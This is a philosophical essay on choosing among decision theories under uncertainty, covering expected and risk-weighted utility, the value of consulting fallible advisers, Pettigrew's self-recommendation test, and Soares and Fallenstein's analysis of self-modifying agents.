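Half of the proof is easy. Whichever theory is correct, asking leads to the option that this theory ranks highest, so no other option can do better than asking on any of the $u_i$, and $f$ can't rank another option above it. The theorem assumes that every theory ranks all the options, without gaps or infinite values.

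The strong version rules out the view that people should do what the correct theory recommends, whatever their evidence. It also rules out the view that they should follow the theory they find most probable. If the most probable theory is indifferent between two options, the other theories must at least be able to break the tie.

But the theorem allows many choices of $f$. A follower of EU could combine the theories' verdicts cautiously, by applying REU's formula to the theories themselves. With $r(p) = p^2$, such a hedger would value asking at 36, passing at 32 and gambling at 30. This hedger and one who uses ECC would both consult the oracle, but without an oracle the cautious one would pass and the other would gamble. Russell shows that if people should also value partial answers, such as learning that one of three theories is false, then $f$ must be a sum, which excludes the cautious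 rule.

### An adviser who is sometimes wrong

No founder is infallible, so the following calculations extend Rita's case to fallible advisers. They do not come from Russell's paper. Suppose the adviser names the correct theory with probability $q$, whichever theory is correct, and the adviser's errors are independent of the coin. Rita will follow the theory the adviser names.

If EU is correct, she gambles with probability $q$ and otherwise passes, so consulting is worth

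$$48q + 32(1 - q) = 32 + 16q$$

If REU is correct, she passes with probability $q$ and otherwise gambles. She then gets at least 32 with probability $(1+q)/2$, and 96 with probability $(1-q)/2$, so consulting is worth

$$32\left(\frac{1+q}{2}\right)^2 + 64\left(\frac{1-q}{2}\right)^2 = 24 - 16q + 24q^2$$

The conditional average of the two is $28 + 12q^2$. Gambling without advice is worth 36, so Rita should consult the adviser only if $q$ is more than about 0.816.

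Under the unconditional rule, consulting is worth 31 whatever $q$ is, so an infallible oracle is worth no more than someone who guesses. The adviser is equally likely to name either theory, so Rita gambles half the time, and the value under this rule does not depend on whether she gambles in the right half of cases.

| Adviser's accuracy | Unconditional average | Conditional average | Gambling without advice |
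|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| 75% | 31 | 34.75 | 36 |
| 90% | 31 | 37.72 | 36 |
| 100% | 31 | 40 | 36 |

The cautious hedger would pass if there were no adviser, and does better by consulting one only if the adviser is more than about 84.1% accurate. So one person might reasonably require 82% accuracy, another 84%, and a third might refuse every adviser, even if they all agree on how good the advisers are. They disagree about how to combine decision theories, which is itself a question in decision theory.

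Whether to ask for advice is also a different question from whether to follow it once heard. If the adviser names REU, Rita's credence in REU rises from 0.5 to $q$, the adviser's accuracy. Gambling is then worth $48(1-q) + 24q$ under the conditional rule, which is less than 32 if $q$ is more than 2/3. If the adviser names EU, she should gamble, as she would have done anyway. So she should follow advice she has heard if $q$ is more than 2/3. If the adviser is 75% accurate, she should avoid hearing the advice, but follow it if she does hear it.

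This gap comes entirely from REU's treatment of risk. If REU is correct, a fallible adviser gives Rita some chance of passing and some chance of gambling, and under REU that mixture is worth less than the average of its parts. If it were worth the average, consulting would be worth $28 + 12q$ instead of $28 + 12q^2$, and asking the adviser would be worthwhile exactly when following the answer was.

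A founder's errors are unlikely to be symmetrical, though. Suppose REU's founder is certain to endorse REU if it is correct, and would concede with probability $a$ if EU were correct. Consulting this founder is worth $32 + 8a$ on the conditional rule, so Rita should ask if the founder is more likely than not to concede when wrong. Suppose instead that she can consult a defender of EU, who is certain to endorse EU if it is correct and would concede with probability $b$ if REU were correct. Consulting the defender is worth $36 - 8b + 12b^2$, so Rita should ask only if $b$ exceeds 2/3. At these thresholds, the founder names the correct theory 75% of the time and the defender 83%.

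A founder who would never concede is useless to Rita on this question, however expert, because the founder would give the same answer whichever theory was correct. Following that answer would just mean keeping the sticker. When deciding whether to ask, a novice should care less about the founder's confidence than about what the founder would have said if the theory were false.

### When normative and empirical information conflict

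Russell's conditional rule always favours learning facts about which decision theory is correct. But when a fallible adviser says "REU", you learn an empirical fact about what the adviser said, which bears on the normative question only because the adviser tends to be right. This is why Rita can value the oracle and still avoid an adviser who is 75% accurate.

Russell proves more generally that anyone who gives any credence to a risk-averse theory like REU can't always value both normative and empirical information. In the example, Rico can keep 23 or accept a bet whose payoff depends on two fair coins and on which decision theory is correct.

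| Payoff of the bet | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Both tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If EU is correct | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| If REU is correct | 96 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

If EU is correct, the bet and the sure option are both worth 23. If REU is correct, the bet is worth 22, as it was for the REU novice who faced the same payoffs earlier. Since passing is better on one theory and no worse on the other, anyone who values normative information in the strong sense should pass.

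Now suppose Rico can first learn how the first coin landed. Whichever side came up, the bet would then be worth more than 23 under REU, as it was for the earlier novice, and still 23 under EU. He would therefore take the bet either way, so looking at the coin has the same result as committing to the bet. Since passing is better than committing, he should refuse to look.

The argument works for any credence in REU above zero. Even a novice who is 99% confident that EU is correct and values normative information in the strong sense will sometimes have to turn down free evidence about coins.

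Those who think free evidence is always worth having can respond by giving up the value of normative information. But by Russell's theorem, they must also give up the form of hedging that makes the oracle worth asking. They can't let a theory like REU affect their choices even as a tie-breaker. An old argument for EU is that its rivals lead people to reject free evidence. Russell notes that this argument now also counts against hedging between EU and those rivals.

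Defenders of normative information can reply that EU may well be the correct theory, and that anyone who knew this should always look at free evidence. But Rico doesn't know that EU is correct, so he should hedge, partly by refusing to look. On this view, being unsure about norms has different consequences from being unsure about coins.

Each principle may also undermine the other. If people must sometimes avoid one kind of information or the other, REU looks less strange for permitting them to avoid information. Russell reports that even Buchak finds avoiding evidence "somewhat unpalatable". Russell doesn't choose between these responses and calls the conflict puzzling.

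Always valuing empirical information is an appealing principle for a novice who can consult a founder. Founders are fallible, so what they say is empirical evidence, and under the principle, the novice should listen whenever listening is free. But if the founder is Buchak, the novice gets this simple advice only by first deciding that REU, Buchak's own theory, should have no influence on the choice.

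### Comparing what is at stake

Both averages require the theories' values to be on one scale. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible for moral theories, since a theory of rights doesn't determine how many units of happiness a broken promise is worth. Decision theories are easier to compare. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, proposes that all reasonable decision theories agree on the value of a sure outcome and disagree only about risky ones. Each theory also specifies which sure outcome is as good as a given gamble, so gambles can be put on the same scale too. Rita's sticker is worth 32 under both EU and REU, and her gamble is worth as much as a sure 48 under EU and a sure 24 under REU.

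MacAskill and colleagues take a similar approach to EDT and CDT. A decision theory specifies how people should act on the values they already have, so both calculations should use the same valuation of outcomes. The theories then differ only in the probabilities they use.

Once the theories share a scale, a choice can matter more under one theory than under another. In Rita's case, the difference between gambling and passing is 16 under EU and 8 under REU, so she should gamble if she gives the theories equal credence, and REU must be twice as probable as EU before she should pass.

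MacAskill and colleagues argue that people already respond to stakes of this kind. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem might contain a million doses of a cure and the transparent box contains a stick of gum. Taking only the opaque box seems right, since it loses at most some gum if CDT is correct. If the transparent box instead contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either a million doses and the gum or nothing, taking both seems right, since it loses only the gum if EDT is correct. Neither theory alone gives both answers, and in a study by MacAskill and colleagues, participants were also more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT than under CDT.

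Their main argument goes much further. Suppose the agent facing the boxes with one dose and ten doses has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT. EDT favors taking one box by 8.8 lives, and CDT favors taking both by 1 life, so the agent should take both boxes when the differences are weighted by credence. But the universe may contain very many other agents who reason in much the same way and face similar problems. Under EDT, taking one box is evidence that they will do so too, and that they will save more lives. Under CDT, these agents make no difference, because the choice has no effect on them.

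The evidential stake has to grow by a factor of 11.25 for 1% credence to be enough. If the agent's taking one box raises the probability that each of the others will do so by one percentage point, 1,025 others are enough. Since the future may contain far more people than that, MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruistic agent should generally act as EDT recommends, even with much higher credence in CDT. They call this the Evidentialist's Wager and say it applies equally to someone unsure between CDT and FDT.

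If the Wager is sound, an altruistic novice should defer to FDT's founders in action even while hardly deferring to them in belief. A novice with only 1% credence in FDT should then act much as a convert would. If the universe is infinite, any credence above zero is enough on one leading way of comparing infinite outcomes.

MacAskill and colleagues answer the complaint that their common scale is biased towards EDT by describing an agent with an evil twin. The agent can take a box with $10,000 for charity, and another which may contain $20,000. The twin faces the same choice with half the money, makes the same decision, and gives the proceeds to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The stake is $10,000 under CDT but only $4,800 under EDT, because the twin's harm cancels half the good that the agent's choice would indicate. So the stakes on their scale aren't always higher under EDT. They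 regard such cases as rare, however, since it would be a coincidence if the choices of very many correlated agents nearly cancelled out.

The conditional rule doesn't block the Wager. It differs from the unconditional rule only when an option's results depend on which theory is correct, and the contents of the boxes don't depend on that.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats this kind of domination as a serious fault in hedging by expected value. Baker's topic is moral uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a moderate theory gives two options values of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. An agent with credence 0.99999 in the moderate theory must still follow the fanatical one, because the second option has an expected value of roughly 15 and the first has roughly 10.

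Baker also rejects the usual repairs. Weighting the theories cautiously, as REU weights outcomes, only postpones the problem. Squaring a credence of 0.01 reduces it to 0.0001, but a large enough stake will outweigh that too. Capping the stakes prevents domination but can erase real differences. Baker shows that a hedger who caps stakes may treat a stake of 100,000 and a stake of 10,000 as equal, and then side with the smaller one because it belongs to a slightly more probable theory. Rescaling the theories statistically, so that none can dominate, makes the hedge insensitive to stakes, although sensitivity to stakes was the main reason for hedging.

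Some of Baker's examples can't arise between decision theories if Harris is right that all such theories give a sure outcome the same value. For any moral theory, Baker allows a copy with the same verdicts and a million times the stakes. On Harris's view, a copy of EU on which Rita's sticker was worth 32 million wouldn't be admissible. Harris points out that it also follows that no gamble could be worth more than its best outcome or less than its worst on any decision theory. But that limit doesn't help against the Wager, where the stakes grow with the number of lives.

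In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes a different remedy for moral theories. Agents should ask how much they would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. Someone who wouldn't care a million times more about an act, even if a fanatical theory were true, needn't give it a million times the weight. This protects people with moderate desires from fanatical theories, but it is less useful against the Wager, which MacAskill and colleagues address to altruists who want to save distant lives as much as nearby ones. It is also harder to apply to EU and REU, since those theories disagree about how much to want a gamble, given how much one wants its outcomes.

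Large stakes also make advice less valuable. Suppose correlated agents raise the evidential stake to 9,900 lives, while the causal stake remains 1, and the novice starts with 1% credence in EDT. The novice will take one box unless advice lowers the odds on EDT from 1:99 to below 1:9,900. The answer "CDT" will lower them that far only if the adviser is more than 99% accurate. The novice would take one box whatever a less reliable adviser said, and so has no practical reason to ask one.

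## Asking each theory whether it recommends itself

A novice who has no neutral standard for comparing decision theories can instead judge each theory by its own standard. People can use a decision theory to choose which decision theory to follow from now on, just as they can use it to choose whether to carry an umbrella. A theory is self-recommending if its own rules permit choosing it, and self-undermining if they don't. Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct.

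In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) proposed a similar test for inductive methods, which are rules for basing credences on evidence. We would like to trust the most accurate method, but we need an inductive method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank one another, where readers must already trust one magazine to look up which is best. He calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. Anyone who trusts a method that fails this test should switch to one it rates as more accurate, so their trust can't be stable.

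It isn't enough for a theory to recommend itself, though. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into the crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes".

### Two arguments for the test

Pettigrew's first argument starts from the point that a theory that does badly in one situation, as REU did with the two bets on a coin, may make up for it elsewhere. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) gives an example where REU makes up for it. Someone follows REU with the very cautious risk function $r(p) = p^3$ and has credence 0.5 that the tennis player Paolini will win a match. A bookmaker will offer two bets in turn, each of which gains 2 or loses 1. The first is a bet that Paolini will win. The second is equally likely to be a bet that she will lose or another bet that she will win.

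This person declines every bet, because each is worth −1 + (0.125 × 3) = −0.625. If the second bet is on Paolini to lose, they miss a sure gain of 1, since one of the two bets was bound to win. But if the second bet repeats the first, accepting both could cost them 2. By their own risk-weighted calculation, accepting every bet is worth about −0.69, and the best policy that accepts any bet is worth about −0.14. Declining everything is worth 0, so they prefer that policy even though it sometimes misses a sure gain.

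To avoid favouring one side, Pettigrew uses each theory to weigh its own successes against its own failures. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Self-recommending decision theories*, a blog post that preceded the paper, that it would beg the question to average each theory's results over all the decisions a person might face. Followers of EU do best on that measure, but averaging over possible decisions is how EU evaluates things.

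The second argument is that a self-undermining theory can't be correct. If it were, whatever it forbids would be irrational, including using the theory itself. But it can't be irrational to use the correct theory of rationality. One could object that the correct theory might be too hard for anyone to apply. Pettigrew replies that the test is for an ideal agent who applies the theory without effort or error, and that the theories that fail the test do so even for such an agent.

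I find the second argument the more doubtful of the two, for a reason that only appears in cases like Newcomb's problem.

### The choice among theories

To apply the test, Pettigrew describes a higher-level decision, the meta decision problem, whose options are decision theories. Each state in this problem specifies which ordinary problem the person will face, which state of the world is actual, and which option the person will take if their theory permits more than one. The utility of a theory in such a state is the utility the person gets from the option it leads them to take.

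Suppose the ordinary problem turns out to be the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 3. Then choosing EU earns 3 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while choosing REU with $r(p) = p^2$ earns 1 either way. The person doesn't know which problem they will face, so they spread their credence over many such problems. Pettigrew assumes that the problem they face gives them no evidence about the state of the world, and that the state doesn't depend on what they choose.

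EU passes this test whatever the person expects to face. Let $\mu(D)$ be their credence that they will face problem $D$, and let $T(D)$ be the option that theory $T$ selects from it. With finitely many problems, the expected utility of following $T$ is

$$EU(T) = \sum_D \mu(D) \sum_s p(s)\,u(T(D), s)$$

The inner sum is the expected utility of the option that $T$ selects from one problem. EU always selects an option that maximizes this sum, so no rival can have a higher inner sum for any problem. The outer sum is a weighted average of the inner sums, so no rival can have a higher total either. This proof uses Leonard Savage's version of EU, in which states are independent of acts.

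### Why REU fails

The proof works because an average of averages is still an average. Risk-weighted values don't combine in this way, as an example from Pettigrew's blog post shows. In this example, a follower of REU with $r(p) = p^2$ will face one of two equally likely problems, and the two states are also equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
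| Problem 1, option B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Problem 2, option C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Problem 2, option D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

REU selects A from the first problem and C from the second. Before the person knows which problem is coming, this policy offers 3, 4, 6 or 19 with equal probability, and is worth

$$3 + r(\tfrac{3}{4}) \times 1 + r(\tfrac{1}{2}) \times 2 + r(\tfrac{1}{4}) \times 13 = 4.875$$

A rule that selects B and D offers 2, 7, 8 or 9, which is worth 5.125, so the follower of REU would rather use that rule. The 19 makes C attractive. In the second problem, it has a probability of 1/2 and a weight of 1/4. Beforehand, its probability is half as large, at 1/4, but its weight is only a quarter as large, at 1/16.

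Two hand-picked problems don't prove much, so Pettigrew considered a much wider range in a 2023 paper. The person will face a problem with two options and two states, and every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They have credence 0.3 in the first state and a risk function of the form $r(p) = p^m$. They are cautious if $m$ is above 1, seek risk if it is below 1, and follow EU if it is exactly 1. Pettigrew calculated which other values of $m$ they would rank above their own.

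| Person's exponent | Exponents they rank above it (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.03 |
| 1 (EU) | none |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 2 |

Every version in the table except EU fails to recommend itself, because its follower would rather use a less extreme one. The two risk-seekers rank EU above their own rule, but the two cautious people don't. By this calculation, a cautious follower of REU has a reason to become somewhat bolder, but not to become neutral about risk.

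Someone who takes the advice may then be advised to switch again. In a similar calculation in the blog post, with whole-number utilities from 0 to 22 and two equally likely states, someone with exponent 2 prefers 1.5, someone with 1.5 prefers 1.4, and so on down to 1.1. This is the instability that Lewis warned about. Pettigrew conjectured that every risk function other than the neutral one fails in this setting, but had no proof.

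The preferred rule isn't always bolder, either. In the handout, Verity has credence 1/3 that Paolini will win and follows REU with $r(p) = p^2$. She will have the chance to buy a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, at a price she doesn't yet know. Pettigrew reports that she wouldn't want anyone with her own credence and risk function to decide for her. The handout doesn't say whom she would prefer, but we can work it out if every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and utility is proportional to money. Let $x$ be the highest price at which her proxy will buy, as a fraction of £10. In units of £10, the policy is worth

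$$-\tfrac{5}{9}x^2 + \tfrac{2}{27}x^3$$

This is negative for every $x$ above 0, so Verity would like a proxy who never buys the bet. But if she decided for herself, she would buy it at any price below about £1.11.

### The argument from Allais

These calculations cover particular risk functions and particular expectations. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, add an argument that applies to any theory that permits the preferences Maurice Allais described in 1953. Allais considered two choices:

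- £1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of £1 million, or a 10% chance of £5 million

Many people take the certain £1 million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. EU rules out this combination. Theories like REU allow it, which is one of their main attractions.

Suppose an investor with these preferences has an 11% chance of facing a choice between two stocks, and has to leave instructions for a broker in case it comes up. The safe stock pays £1 million. The risky one pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the investor will get £1 million when the choice doesn't come up, the instructions amount to Allais's first choice, so the investor tells the broker to buy the safe stock. If the investor will get nothing in that case, the instructions amount to his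 second, so the investor tells the broker to buy the risky one.

But an investor who actually faced the two stocks would have the same choice in both cases. Their instruction to the broker therefore contradicts their own choice in one case, the first if they would buy the risky stock and the second if they would buy the safe one. If they are indifferent, adding a pound to the risky stock's payoffs creates the same conflict, given some mild further assumptions. Pettigrew and colleagues show that a similar case exists for any violation of the Independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which is preferred. REU violates this axiom unless its risk function is neutral.

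### Replies on behalf of REU

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak, the founder of REU, answers related objections about the Allais preferences and about bets that guarantee a loss, but it appeared five years before Pettigrew's blog post. Pettigrew and colleagues consider three replies that a defender might make to the new test.

A defender could reply that REU is a theory of ordinary choices, not of choices between policies. This is hard to maintain, because REU depends only on utilities and probabilities, and the investor's instructions have the same utilities and probabilities as Allais's lotteries. The defender would have to explain why a lottery ticket and an instruction to a broker should be treated differently when they offer the same prizes at the same odds.

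Another reply is to let the investor's credences about the stocks change on learning which choice has come up. The right changes would make the investor's later choice match the earlier instructions. Pettigrew and colleagues call this reply "a significant bullet to bite", and it would be an odd way to save a theory of choice, since learning which choice has come up is no evidence about the stocks.

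The third reply is better. The investor's situation is contrived, and few people face an 11% chance of one particular choice and an 89% chance of a fixed sum. A theory that fails only for such people might still suit everyone else. Pettigrew and colleagues respond with more calculations, covering nine credences, exponents from 0.5 to 2 (excluding 1), and 25 ways of spreading expectations over problems with two options. In every combination, the follower of REU would prefer another policy. But they have no general proof, and no proof could cover all expectations, because anyone who is certain which problem they will face will be satisfied with their own theory.

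A defender could also recommend resolute choice, which uses REU only once, to choose a policy for all the decisions one might face. The investor would then follow the broker's instructions even after coming to prefer the other stock. This removes the conflict, but it takes away much of what made REU attractive. To decide whether to accept a coin toss, a resolute follower also needs to know what else they might have faced. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise a related objection in *No escape from Allais*. They argue that REU applies only to "grand world" decisions, roughly those whose outcomes settle everything the person cares about, and that it has trouble producing the usual Allais preferences in those decisions.

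### Other theories that pass or fail

Some philosophers think that a person's evidence may support only a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.3, and represent that person's opinion by a set of credence functions. Under one rule for such people, Γ-Maximin, they should choose the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Pettigrew and colleagues test the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The person is equally likely to face either of two choices about the next ball.

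| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, option E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Choice 1, option F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Choice 2, option E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Choice 2, option F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Γ-Maximin selects E in the first choice and F in the second, because their odds are known. Averaged over the two choices, this policy gives £5 whatever the colour of the ball. The opposite policy gives £6 whatever the colour, so a follower of Γ-Maximin must prefer the opposite policy to their own.

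In 2023 Pettigrew counted two more popular rules, E-Admissibility and Maximality, as failures. E-Admissibility permits an option if at least one credence function in the set ranks it best, and Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it on every function in the set. The 2025 paper says that neither rule straightforwardly undermines itself, because a follower may pick one credence function from the set and always maximise expected utility by it. However, the follower often may not toss a coin between the permitted options. Pettigrew's handout therefore distinguishes strong failure, where every way of following a theory is impermissible by its own rules, from weak failure, where only some ways are.

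Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. It easily passes Pettigrew's test. If the person might face a problem in which both options pay the minimum utility, every decision theory has the same worst case, so none beats Maximin. But under Maximin, people should take £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. According to the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's announcement of the *John Locke Lectures* (2025), Pettigrew's objection applies to every theory considered except EU, but the handout lists Maximin and two related rules as sometimes passing.

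### How much passing shows

A theory that permits every option also passes the test, since it permits choosing itself. Pettigrew therefore treats the test as a way to eliminate theories, not to establish them. EU's success is more impressive, because EU forbids a great deal but not choosing itself. But Maximin is also strict, and it passes for a reason that has little to do with its merits.

The history of Lewis's test shows that its strictness can depend on a technical detail. Lewis applied it to Rudolf Carnap's family of methods for predicting what kind of thing will come next. Each method adds $\lambda$ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones. If there are two kinds and the only thing we have seen was of the first kind, the method with $\lambda = 2$ gives a credence of 2/3 that the next will also be of the first kind, and the method with $\lambda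 = 0$ gives 1.

Lewis proved that on any given sample exactly one of these methods is immodest, which seemed to solve the problem of choosing between them. But if the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing, the immodest method is $\lambda = 0$, which absurdly jumps to certainty on almost no evidence. Stephen Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had set up the calculation wrongly. As Lewis (1974) explains in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, Spielman's remedy was to define a method's accuracy without counting circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. On that definition, every method in the family is immodest, so the test eliminates none of them.

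Causal and evidential decision theory are harder cases. The proof that EU passes assumes that states don't depend on acts, and the two theories disagree about how to handle cases where they do. Pettigrew's 2023 paper leaves open whether they pass. The 2025 paper notes that a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem should pay for a pill that will make them take one box, if they can take the pill before the prediction is made. Causal decision theory therefore seems to fail the test as stated. Pettigrew and colleagues excuse this failure because the pill changes the contents of the box, whereas the investor's instructions have no effect on the stocks.

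This is a reasonable distinction, but it weakens the second argument for the test. If it can sometimes be rational to avoid using the correct theory, even when using it takes no effort, then self-undermining alone doesn't refute a theory. The critic also has to show that the theory fails in a situation where nothing responds to the method a person uses to choose. REU fails in such situations, so the exception doesn't help it.

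### A problem for every theory

A theory that passes its own test may still do worse than a rival in a particular case. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct such a case against any theory X. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it and is empty if X permits it. The agent knows this and may take only one box.

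If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while followers of a theory that requires the opaque box get $2,000. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while followers of a theory that requires the transparent box get $1,000. If X permits both, the opaque box is empty, so followers of a theory that requires the transparent box do at least as well as any follower of X, and better than those who pick the opaque box. Amending X to deal with this case produces a new theory, and the same recipe produces a case against that theory too.

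Skalse responds to the obvious objection, that the problem is unfair, by pointing out that it doesn't punish anyone for following X. The contents of the boxes are the same for everybody, and each agent's payoff depends only on which box they take. The setup requires only that someone can work out what X recommends, whereas Newcomb's problem requires someone to predict the agent.

Skalse thinks two other responses may succeed. The first is that a follower of X and a follower of a rival theory may face different problems, even with identical boxes in front of them. Agents who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so the two will have different credences when they choose. But this response would also rule out some comparisons between followers of CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem, which may be unwelcome. The second is that X is right to require the transparent box, because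 its followers would get nothing if it required the opaque one. But then it is hard to explain why a follower of a rival theory isn't making a mistake by taking the $2,000, unless what is rational for a person depends on which theory they follow.

Skalse's recipe is consistent with Pettigrew's proof because the proof starts from settled credences, and in the case against EU no credence about the opaque box is stable. If EU forbids taking the box, the box contains $2,000, and anyone who knows that should take it by EU's own rule. If EU permits taking the box, it is empty, and anyone who knows that should leave it. A founder can always find a problem in which followers of a rival theory do worse than someone else, so a single example of this kind gives a novice only weak evidence against the rival or for the founder.

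### Judging founders by the test

Founders can often dismiss an objection by saying that the critic has assumed a rival theory. Buchak can't say that here, because the figures of 4.875 and 5.125 come from Buchak's own formula, and a novice can check them without taking a side. Buchak could still deny that a correct theory has to recommend itself, or that people should have the expectations on which REU fails. Those would be substantive replies that the novice would have to assess. But merely repeating that REU is the right way to treat risk wouldn't answer the objection, which grants that for the sake of argument.

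Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. Suppose a novice has credence 0.2 in a founder's theory and is sure that the correct theory would pass. If half of all incorrect theories would also pass, a pass raises the novice's credence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. If nine in ten would pass, it rises only to about 0.22. A failure would reduce it to 0. If the novice instead allows a 10% chance that the correct theory fails, perhaps because of doubts about Pettigrew's second argument, and half of the incorrect theories fail, a failure would still reduce the credence to about 0.05.

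The test also bears on whether to let a theory's founder decide for you. Pettigrew's handout explains self-recommendation in terms of delegation. If a theory is strongly self-recommending, a follower would be happy to let anyone who uses it in the same way choose for them. A novice who follows EU can therefore hand a decision to an expert who also follows EU and has the same credences and utilities. But a novice who has come to accept REU may prefer to hand the decision to someone other than Buchak, even if they share her credences, utilities and attitude to risk exactly.

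## Delegating the choice to an idealised reasoner

A novice who can't choose between decision theories might hope to leave the choice to a better reasoner, such as an imagined person who never makes mistakes or an AI system far more capable than any philosopher. Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a reasoner who is good enough at decisions should get this one right too, whatever theory it starts with. The novice would then only need to find a capable reasoner, without first working out which theory is correct.

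Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, reject this hope in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They raise it as an objection to their own research, because programmers may not need to study decision theory if an intelligent enough machine would repair its own way of deciding. Soares later founded FDT with Yudkowsky, so he has a stake in CDT's failure. But the main argument relies on CDT's own calculations, which a novice can check.

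### What the ideal would be

An idealised decision procedure would take a description of an environment, an agent inside it and some preferences, and identify the best action available to that agent. Nobody could run it, but it would define what practical methods should approximate. The research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compares it to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of perfect chess, which involves searching the whole tree of possible games. That search is infeasible, but describing it makes clear what a practical chess program is meant to approximate.

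The obvious way to define an ideal reasoner is as one that calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest. The difficulty is working out what would happen if the agent took each action. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take exactly one action, so evaluating any other means imagining a world in which the program produces an output that it doesn't produce. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are different ways of imagining that world. Two flawless reasoners with the same information and preferences can therefore disagree about the best action, and "whatever an ideal reasoner would choose" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the reasoner evaluates the actions it won't take.

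### An agent about to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein's central example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that know they are identical. The table gives the payoffs to one of them.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Since the programs must do the same thing, each will get either 2 or 1. But neither can affect the other's action, so under CDT each treats that action as fixed. If the other program cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$. Defecting is worth more whatever $p$ is, so both programs defect and get 1.

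Now suppose the agent can rewrite its own code before anyone copies it. The copy will inherit any changes, so if the agent turns itself into a program that cooperates, both players will cooperate and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite.

If the agent misses that chance and gets another after the copying, CDT gives the opposite advice, because a rewrite can no longer affect the copy. It would reduce the agent's payoff from 3 to 2 if the copy cooperates, and from 1 to 0 if it defects. The agent leaves its code alone, the copy reasons the same way, and both get 1.

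The early rewrite, like the pill that a causal decision theorist should buy before facing Newcomb's problem, shows that CDT doesn't always recommend itself. This alone wouldn't threaten delegation if agents that started with CDT rewrote themselves to follow a better theory, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that they would stop halfway. At any time $t$, a CDT agent prefers a successor whose later choices all follow the policy that would have been best to adopt at $t$, given what the agent could affect at $t$. If the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, its successor will cooperate with a copy made on Wednesday but defect against one made on Monday.

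Soares and Fallenstein describe this in terms of an "optimization target", which combines an agent's preferences with its way of evaluating hypothetical actions. A CDT agent's preferences stay the same, but its target drifts as more of the world passes out of its causal reach. The agent has a reason to stop the drift, but no reason to reverse drift that has already happened.

### Retro Blackmail

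Someone could exploit a successor even if it does badly only in problems that began before it existed. Soares and Fallenstein give an example called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI agent and can use it to predict what the agent will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether the agent will do so.

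If the original code leads the agent to take the chance, the researcher will foresee a refusal and leave the virus alone, so the agent will lose nothing. If the code leads the agent to decline, the agent will lose $100 million.

Under CDT, the agent declines the rewrite because the researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect. Let $x$ be the agent's credence that the researcher will release the virus. Without the rewrite, the agent expects to lose $100x$ million dollars. With it, the agent would refuse to pay and suffer the damage, so it expects to lose $150x$ million. By this calculation, the rewrite only adds $50x$ million to the expected loss. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain of the attack would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

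Acting earlier wouldn't help the agent, because its original code is older than any choice it makes. But a designer chooses that code, and a designer who followed CDT and expected this kind of blackmail would write a program that refuses to pay. That program wouldn't follow CDT, and an agent already built to follow CDT wouldn't rewrite itself to match it.

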